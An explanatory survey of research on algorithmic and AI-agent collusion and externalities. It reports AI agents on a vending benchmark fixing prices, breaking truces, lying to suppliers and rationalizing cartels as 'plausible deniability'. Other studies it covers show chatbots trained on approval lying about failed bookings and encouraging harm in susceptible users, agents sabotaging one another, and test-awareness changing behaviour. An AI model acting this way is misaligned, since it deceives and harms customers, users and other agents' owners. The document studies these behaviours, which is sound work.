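Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fixing prices and dividing markets. In one run, it considered whether rivals might report it for collusion and decided that the simulation allowed price coordination. It then accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It often threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed price.

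The next test, in June, compared Opus 4.8 with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the result suggests but does not establish that Fable 5 forms them more often. In five separate Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

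Part of the difference may be because Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 compete on a simulated San Francisco street. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents were paying $1.50 for a drink when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

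*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch story, reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but declined to report Sol to the simulated management because it considered Sol's behaviour competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

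This betrayal is unsurprising because Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest product. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents per sale on a third of the sales. If one of them alone cuts its price to $2.14, it earns 64 cents per sale on all of the sales, nearly three times as much in total. In the two-seller logit market at a price of 1.776, a one-cent cut would bring only about 2 percent more customers, so an agreement there would be much less fragile.

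Later agreements broke down too. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The technology site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also began selling wholesale and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices.

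The number of cartels is therefore a poor measure of the harm to customers. An agreement could cost them a lot if it lasts a season, but prices may end up lower than before if it collapses overnight.

Later models have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports no collusion by any of the three models in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

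| Model | Test | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 business simulations | Cartels in 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 business simulations | Cartels in 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 Arena runs | Never accepted a proposal |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 Arena games | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 Arena games | None |

The rivals changed along with the models, so differences between the rows may not come from the models alone. Opus 5.5 did not collude, but it played only against two models that didn't either. It still misled a new supplier in one negotiation, multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claiming that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. It also refused refunds to customers.

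### Stating a rule and then going round it

In experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents arrived at high prices while writing about price wars and stable margins. Their reasoning resembles that of a shopkeeper who sees that undercutting the shop next door will hurt both shops. None of the reported themes in the agents' writing involved breaking a rule.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a rival called Owen. It was unsure whether the agreement would violate competition rules, but wrote that it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs found this kind of rationalization more often in Fable 5 than in any other model it had tested. TechRepublic describes a similar sequence in Opus 5, which noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman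 Act, the main US law against cartels, and later proposed price floors and a division of products.

If a human manager had written those notes, a court would probably treat them as evidence of intent. A language model's notes call for more caution because its stated reasons may not be what produced the action. An agent in a year-long simulation also has limited memory, so by the time it proposes a cartel it may no longer have access to the rule it wrote earlier. Forgetting would explain the inconsistency, but not the later note, which contains both the doubt about legality and the cover story.

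An owner who asked only for profit did not request a cartel, whatever the agent wrote. But the agent's notes and emails are in plain language, so an owner who reads them can claim ignorance much less plausibly than the owner of a Q-table with thousands of numbers.

Agents also give different reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined, it seemed to fear the consequences. For example, it called one proposal "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that refuses for that reason may accept such a proposal once it concludes that nobody will punish it.

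Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. Another possibility is that the model learned from business writing to treat bluffing and price coordination as far more ordinary than fraud. Knowledge of the rule was not enough to stop the model, and in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it either.

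### Pressure in the prompt and awareness of the test

Andon Labs' results come from a harsh environment. The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes the Arena prompt used to test another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The prompt tells agents that they are competing with others at the same location and threatens to shut down all but "the most profitable agents". In the July contest, management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never intervened. TechRepublic argues that an agent in this position may learn that complaints and ethical limits don't change the outcome.

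The threat probably encourages lying and broken promises, but its effect on cartels is less obvious. An agent that must beat its rivals gains nothing from making them richer, so lasting cooperation should be less attractive in such a contest than under a simple instruction to maximize profit. This fits the July contest, in which agents easily agreed on prices and then betrayed each other.

Pressure cannot explain all the evidence, since the prompt in *Who Leads and Who Collects* contains no threat and prices were still high. Pressure matters more in explaining the explicit cartels, which also required a way to communicate. The vending experiments are better evidence that a model can form a cartel under pressure than of how often a model would form one when running an ordinary shop.

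The agents may also treat the market as a game. Opus 4.8 often wrote that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 justified keeping a customer's refund by saying that customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that colludes because it thinks no real person will pay might behave better in a real shop. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established whether models can tell a test from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. An agent that mistook a real shop for a test could harm real customers.

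Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blogger called peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The task did not involve pricing, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

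Fable 5.2 also recognized Vending-Bench itself. Citing a post by Andon Labs, the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recalled the benchmark's published paper, including that each product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as possible test questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result.

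The thirty refusals by Opus 5.5 are therefore hard to interpret. In Anthropic's own audits, a reviewer examines a model's internal signals and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it did in 36 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema also points out that Anthropic offers little estimate of how such awareness changes behaviour. But if the two models are about equally alert to tests, awareness alone is a poor explanation for why Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 joined none.

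## Costs pushed onto others outside retail pricing

The agents discussed so far all sold things to customers, so the harm could depend on something specific to retail. Researchers have also trained agents to trade stocks, please users, win votes and share a computer system. In most of these experiments, the agents reached their goal in a way that left somebody else worse off, although nobody had asked them to. The evidence is weaker than for pricing because few groups have studied each setting and nearly all the people in the experiments are simulated.

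### Traders who hold back

A trader who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but each purchase raises the price and reduces the profit on the next one. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied groups of such traders, usually two, in an extended version of a standard model of informed trading.

Suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, two traders know it is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Under the study's formulas, with that price sensitivity held fixed, competing traders buy 400 shares each. The price rises to $108, and each trader earns 400 × $4 = $1,600. Traders in a cartel would buy less, which is their equivalent of shops keeping prices high. Each would buy only 300 shares, so the price would stop at $106 and each would earn $1,800. Either trader could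 then cheat by buying 450 shares, earning $2,025 and leaving the other with $1,350.

The investors who sell to the traders bear most of the cost, because they sell shares worth $112 for $106 instead of $108. The price also moves only halfway to the share's true value, rather than the two-thirds it would move under competition, so anyone who uses it to judge the company gets a worse estimate.

Dou and colleagues replaced the two traders with Q-learners, each maximizing its own trading profit. Each Q-learner knew the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. It never saw the other's order. Other investors also moved the price, including "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The Q-learners' average profits were between the competitive and cartel levels at every amount of noise trading tested, and were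 highest with very little noise trading or a lot.

When there was little noise and many investors traded without regard to information, the Q-learners learned a reward-punishment scheme. They placed small orders until the price strayed too far from its usual level, then traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profit. Such a scheme works only if traders can tell from the price when somebody has overtraded. With a lot of noise they can't, and Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain the scheme.

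The Q-learners still earned extra profit in noisy markets because of a bias in how they learned. If a large order coincides with noise traders buying the same asset, it loses money, and the Q-learner lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them. The estimate then stays too low because the agent gathers no new evidence. After a lucky result, the agent repeats the order and soon corrects its overestimate. Large orders have the most variable profits, so they are the most likely to be dropped after bad luck. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and label the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

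Changing the traders' patience distinguishes the two mechanisms, as it did for sellers. Patience increased the extra profit when the Q-learners used punishment but made little difference when they over-pruned. The extra profit came mainly at the expense of information-insensitive investors under punishment and of noise traders under over-pruning.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for over-pruning, where no trader threatens another. But it concerns only the label and doesn't change how much money the other investors lose.

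Slow learning is a bigger problem for applying the result to real markets. The Q-learners took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At a thousand rounds a second during normal US trading hours, that is between one day and more than eight years. The simulated traders also learn a new true value every round, whereas real traders seldom get such exact information, and certainly not a thousand times a second.

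The traders in the main experiments also ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but isn't necessary, and they doubt that a firm would upgrade its algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. If a firm kept a poor algorithm for that reason, the result would be partly intended.

### Bubbles that exploit trend followers

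Those Q-learners only react to what has already happened. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a second study, in which the same three researchers gave the traders a way to plan, so they could anticipate how a trade would change the market later. The new market included trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

The planning agents learned to create bubbles. When an asset's true value rose, they bought together and pushed its price above the new value. They then sold together while the trend followers were still overpaying. The agents also learned to do the reverse, driving a price too low and profiting from its recovery. Their only assigned goal was to trade profitably, and they had no way to communicate. The trend followers bore the direct cost, and prices became more volatile for everyone. *How AI Planning Could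 Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) brought the work to a wider audience.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why buying together to inflate a price is harder than holding back. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, and joint buying takes the price to $120. Each trader then wants to sell first, because the first seller gets close to $120 and the second gets less. Punishment is also weak, since a trader who spoils the plan early leaves no large bubble for the others to exploit. When trend following was strong, the agents overcame both problems by using layered versions of the price triggers from the first study.

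The agents moved the price with real trades. Spoofing, another well-known form of manipulation, uses orders that the trader means to cancel before anyone accepts them. Regulators have usually looked for communication or intent in such cases, and Goldstein argues that this approach may need to change for algorithms.

Goldstein also argues that these results carry over to real markets more easily than the results of experiments on people, because an algorithm cannot detect that it is in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but a Q-learner will still behave differently if the real market has other traders, other costs or slower feedback. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the simulations against actual trading.

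The type of agent matters too. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated Q-learning and language-model investors deciding whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. When there was a risk of default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile. If a fund has to sell assets quickly to pay investors who leave, those who stay can lose money. The language-model investors understood the situation better, but their beliefs differed, which made their behaviour less coordinated and harder to predict.

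### Market makers that competed

Trading agents do not always find a way to profit at everyone else's expense. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) studied market makers, agents that offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a higher one. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is the market maker's income and a cost to its customers.

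Agent A first learned alone in its market, and other agents then learned to trade against it. B1 maximized its own profit, B2 received the negative of A's reward and so gained only when A did badly, and a hybrid agent could shift between those goals. When each was later tested alone, A quoted an average spread of 4.96 and B1 quoted 4.19, so learning alongside a rival had made B1 about 16 percent cheaper for customers. B2 was designed to harm its rival, but customers benefited because it took orders aggressively from a profit-seeking rival and narrowed the average spread.

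Wide spreads would have been very profitable in this market. A market maker with no competitor fills nearly every order at any permitted spread, so two that widened their spreads together would have lost few customers. But the agents had little chance to discover this in the study's set-up. They could not see each other's quotes, and each newcomer trained separately against a version of A that had stopped learning. A could not learn to retaliate, and A and the newcomer could not develop the shared errors that arise when agents learn at the same time. The study shows that profit-seeking agents can compete under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they all kept learning together.

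### Models trained on users' approval

In the trading studies, the losers were on the other side of a transaction. A chatbot can also harm the person it is talking to if its training rewards it for winning that person's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly trained it to get positive feedback, using conversations that simulated users had liked or disliked.

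In one task, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good feedback when the model encouraged them. The model learned to do this within a few rounds of training.

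Most people would not reward such advice, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Even when these were 2 percent of all users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. It learned to do this because treating the two groups differently won approval from both. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, and giving everyone good advice would have lost that of the 2 percent.

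This also made the harm hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In the booking task, the researchers used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the trained model steered more users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

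The main weakness is that no real users took part. The susceptible users were often explicitly described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result held when the researchers left that out. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on evaluators' feedback learned to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. The stakes in that study were lower, but the evaluators were harder to target because the models had no information about them individually.

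Whether this is the same problem as high prices depends on what the company wants. A travel company loses customers who reach the airport without a ticket, so approval is a faulty measure of what it wants, as points were in the boat race. A company that earns money from the time people spend with a chatbot may profit from their dependence, in which case the reward produces what the company wants.

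### Winning sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing drafts, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning draft. In the more successful of two methods, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

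The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. Another model then checked each message against the original description, biography or article. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far above 50 percent the trained model scored in direct contests with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Harmful messages before and after training |
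|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

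One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Such errors harm buyers, voters and readers. The audience in the experiment saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalize the errors. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to catch some invented details.

The size of the effect varies widely. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, and it stayed close to 4.8 percent in every repeat of the check. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand, and in two of the three checks the rate was the same before and after training. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent rise in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain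 raised Llama's rate of deception by 5.7 percent.

Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

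Real people also compared pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost exactly the rate in simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on people, but we can't tell from it whether the false claims persuaded them.

Companies could do this kind of training today with little resistance from model providers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data, but they found no similar restriction on training models to increase sales or attract attention on social media.

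### A flooded job queue

Agents can also harm one another's owners by overusing a shared resource. Anthropic asked language-model agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents were trying to get their own jobs accepted and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

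In a simplified queue that picks requests at random, each agent has an incentive to send more requests. If ten agents each send one request a second, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that raises its rate to 30 gets 30 out of every 39 places, or 77 percent, and the others drop to under 3 percent each. Once they all send 30, each is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10, and no agent gains by slowing down alone.

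The agents' similarity probably made the rush more sudden, and Anthropic also blames it for the collusion in its pricing game. But the incentive would push quite different agents in the same direction. The example is also only one run, and nobody can say how much work the flood prevented without knowing how many jobs the system could have accepted.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents harmed each other deliberately. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. One planned to disguise its program as a rival's.

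The agents' owners had asked only for a finished program, and any owner could have lost their work. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Here the agents did damage in order to reach their goal, whereas in the queue the damage was a by-product.

### One agent or several

As in pricing, the agent's objective in each of the harmful examples counted a private gain, such as profit, approval or accepted jobs, and left out a cost to somebody else. The agent also had enough freedom to find a strategy that increased its gain by imposing that cost. The market makers had the same kind of objective, but their training gave them little opportunity to find such a strategy together.

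The cases differ most in how many agents the harm requires.

| What the agents pursued | Strategy | Who paid | Are several agents needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading profit | Placing small orders | Other investors | No, a sole informed trader would also hold back |
| Trading profit, with planning | Creating and exploiting bubbles | Trend followers | Perhaps not, if one trader is large enough |
| Users' approval | Lying and encouraging harmful choices | Users, especially susceptible ones | No |
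| Sales, votes or attention | False or inflammatory messages | Buyers, voters and readers | No |
| Accepted jobs | Constant requests | Owners of the other agents | Yes |

A sole informed trader in the first example would buy 600 shares, the same number the two-trader cartel buys in total. Adding a second trader should have helped other investors, but the traders' learned restraint removed that benefit. When over-pruning leads both traders to order too little, both can earn more, whereas a sole trader that made the same mistake would lose profit.

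The harm in the persuasion studies requires only one agent. El and Zou write about competition, but their training compares drafts by the same model, so a firm with no rivals could use it too. This affects the remedy, because more sellers or traders usually make it harder to keep prices high or orders small, while more firms competing for the same audience could give each firm more reason to mislead it. El and Zou did not vary the number of competitors, so they did not test this.

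It also affects what testing before release can find. A developer could catch the booking lies by testing one model, if the test included failed bookings. But testing one queue agent would show only that it asks for a place very often, which does little damage until many other agents do the same.

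## Prices in real markets after firms adopt algorithms

Economists who study real markets usually don't know which program each seller runs or what the competitive price would be. They seldom even know when a firm adopted pricing software, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. Firms that buy such software may also differ from their competitors in other ways that affect prices. Only a few studies have tried to overcome these problems, and the programs they cover include both software that probably learns and fixed rules that a person wrote.

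### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every new price in real time to a government unit, which shares it with websites and apps. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to study what happened to stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

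The researchers had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from pricing behavior. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary of the accepted paper. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to changes in the crude oil price and the local weather. They then used a statistical test to find the week in which each of these four measures changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

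Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading if, for example, better managers were more likely to buy the software. The researchers used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect a station's margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidize new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station's local market. This method would fail if headquarters introduced a new pricing policy along with the software. As a check, in a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used local broadband quality instead, since most of this software runs in the cloud, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

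Adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The estimated size of the increase has changed between versions:

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 draft | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted paper, as summarized by Clark and Ershov | 15% | Almost 40% |

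The last row is the best guide to the published result, but some sources still cite the other figures. Friedrich and colleagues quote 38 percent without mentioning that it applies only where all the stations adopted. A notice on MSI's site (2024) for a talk Ershov gave in July 2024 lists the rise in such markets as 30 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. In the 2021 draft, the 38 percent rise was 3.2 cents a litre, or 1.60 euros on a 50-litre tank.

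The comparison with lone stations is the most persuasive part of the study. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. In the 2021 draft, lone stations' average margins did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell. But the draft defined a lone station as the only one in its postcode, so some may have had a competitor just across the boundary.

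The stations' reactions to each other's prices suggest why both had to adopt the software. Once both had, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station that undercuts such a rival wins extra customers only briefly. If only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting a slower competitor.

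Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers take this delay as a sign that the software was learning, since simulated sellers also need a long time to reach high prices. But even at ten price changes a day, a station makes only 3,650 in a year, while the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. If the stations' software did learn to keep prices high, it needed far fewer price changes to do so. This is possible, since such programs begin by training on past data, according to Clark and Ershov. Managers could also have caused the delay by gradually raising the margins they allowed the software to charge.

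The researchers did not know what software any station was using. In their publicity, vendors describe machine learning and say that most customers let the program run without intervention. But Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two neighbouring stations may therefore have used the same program, perhaps one that used data from both. The high margins could come from a shared supplier rather than from two agents that learned separately.

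### Repricing rules on Amazon

Many merchants on Amazon use much simpler software, which follows fixed rules such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff compared prices before and after merchants started using such software. It first caused a price war, in which those merchants' prices fell by about 17 percent and market prices by about 10 percent.

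The companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. A merchant's software might undercut its rivals all day and then return to a high price overnight. When a merchant adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Prices then moved in cycles of sudden jumps and gradual undercutting, like those in Klein's simulations.

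If both effects applied to the same product, a market price of $100 would first fall to about $90 and then rise to just over $100. The two estimates cover different sets of products, but they roughly suggest that resetting may mostly undo the savings that repricing tools first brought. Musolff's model predicts a worse outcome for customers, with the average price over the cycle equal to the monopoly price. Cycling was still relatively rare, even among products with at least one merchant known to use a repricing tool.

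The software companies designed the resetting rules to avoid intense competition, so these high prices were intended. Musolff's study is good evidence that simple software can lead competitors to raise their prices, but it can't show whether learning agents would find such a strategy by themselves.

The slides for another study, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, report evidence from Amazon that pricing algorithms can help consumers when shoppers consider only a few products. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, shoppers typically scan about 15 products, and algorithmic prices tend to be higher when they compare more. The researchers had to infer which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices moved together. This measure is weak because merchants who buy from the same wholesaler may change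 prices together without using algorithms.

### Fast and slow retailers

Pricing software can also raise prices by letting one seller react faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied this in a market for allergy medicines. Their 2021 working paper describes hourly prices from five large online retailers, which changed their prices at different regular intervals. The faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that reacted to rivals' prices, and they charged less, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*. Brown and MacKay inferred the rules from the timing of price changes and did not see the software, so they could not tell whether a particular rule was fixed or learned.

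In the logit market with two headphone sellers, prices can rise when one seller updates its price more often than the other. Suppose the first seller sets its price once a week, while the second uses software that resets its price every hour to whatever earns the most at that moment. The first seller knows the software will quickly respond to any price cut with its own, so it has less reason to make one. Its most profitable price is about 1.64, and the software responds with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.473. The slow seller's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237 a round, and the fast seller's rises to 0.295.

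The software sets whatever price is best for its seller in the current round, and the slower seller takes that into account, but neither seller is punishing the other. As in Brown and MacKay's data, the faster seller charges less, so someone who only compared the two sellers' prices could conclude that the software had made headphones cheaper, even though both sellers had raised their prices.

Brown and MacKay's model implies that one fast seller is enough to raise prices, but in Germany a single adopter in a two-station market had no measurable effect. This may be because petrol stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day, so buying it made a station only slightly faster. In Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), one fast seller that commits to its algorithm can leave consumers even worse off than full collusion would. That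 result comes from theory and simulation, and nobody has yet measured it in a real market.

### Rent-setting software that pools landlords' data

American landlords have used pricing software since about 2005. The largest supplier, RealPage, collects private data from its customers and recommends a rent for each available apartment. Managers can reject the recommendations but reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim studied annual rents and occupancy in large apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They identified adopters from old conference websites, press releases and social media. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software, including buildings run by each of the 20 largest management companies.

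The researchers therefore knew which company's software a landlord used, information that the German study lacked. They still had no access to the program, so they could not tell whether it calculated the best rent for one building if its neighbours keep their rents where they are, or the best rent for all of its users together.

Rents can be much higher when buildings set them jointly than when each building prices alone. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 4.8 percent of its demand, because tenants can move next door. If all buildings raise their rents by 1 percent, demand falls by only about 1.9 percent. A landlord maximizes profit where (rent − cost) / rent equals 1 divided by the percentage of demand lost when rent rises by 1 percent. If an apartment costs $1,000 a month to provide, the most profitable rent is $1,264 for a building pricing alone and $2,075 if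 all buildings price jointly.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that joint pricing by RealPage's users would cost tenants about $70 a month for each affected apartment and $3.8 billion a year in total. According to its appendix, the council assumed that a 1 percent rent increase reduces demand by 4.8 percent when each building prices alone, and that this figure falls in a straight line towards 1.9 percent as more buildings use the software. In one example, if a quarter of the apartments priced jointly, their rent would be about $1,325, or 4.9 percent more than if each building priced alone.

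The council assumed that the landlords coordinate, so its estimate can't be evidence that they do. RealPage told Axios (2025) that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions". The two percentages come from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to test whether landlords coordinated. They first compared buildings that had adopted pricing algorithms with similar buildings that had not. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. Software that responds quickly to demand would produce the recession pattern, while a landlord cartel would do the opposite. Better forecasting and coordination would both have raised rents in the recovery, so those years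 alone cannot distinguish between them.

In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster reactions to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so they can't explain this pattern on their own. The share of landlords using a different company's software had no significant effect.

Higher costs could also produce high rents and more empty apartments, and an outsider cannot see a landlord's costs. Suppose an economist studying the headphone market knows how customers choose and sees both shops charging 1.776. That price fits competition between shops with a unit cost of 1.35, but it also fits a joint monopoly with a unit cost of 0.30. The true cost is 1.00, so the shops' pricing is somewhere between competition and joint monopoly. Petrol is easier to study because wholesale prices are public.

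Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether landlords who use the same pricing software set rents jointly or independently. They estimated renters' demand in ten cities and calculated what landlords' costs would have to be under each explanation. If an explanation is right, the unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to factors that affect what landlords can charge but not what they spend. Joint pricing among users of the same software passed this test better than independent pricing, but the researchers found no significant sign of coordination between users of rival programs. The test only compares two explanations, so the one that does better may still not be quite right.

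Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra rent at $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Their paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on the 4.2 million apartments it mentions comes to about $1.26 billion. Their slides for a conference six days after the paper's date give $53 a month. The estimates range from $25 to $70, and all of them depend on the same model of demand.

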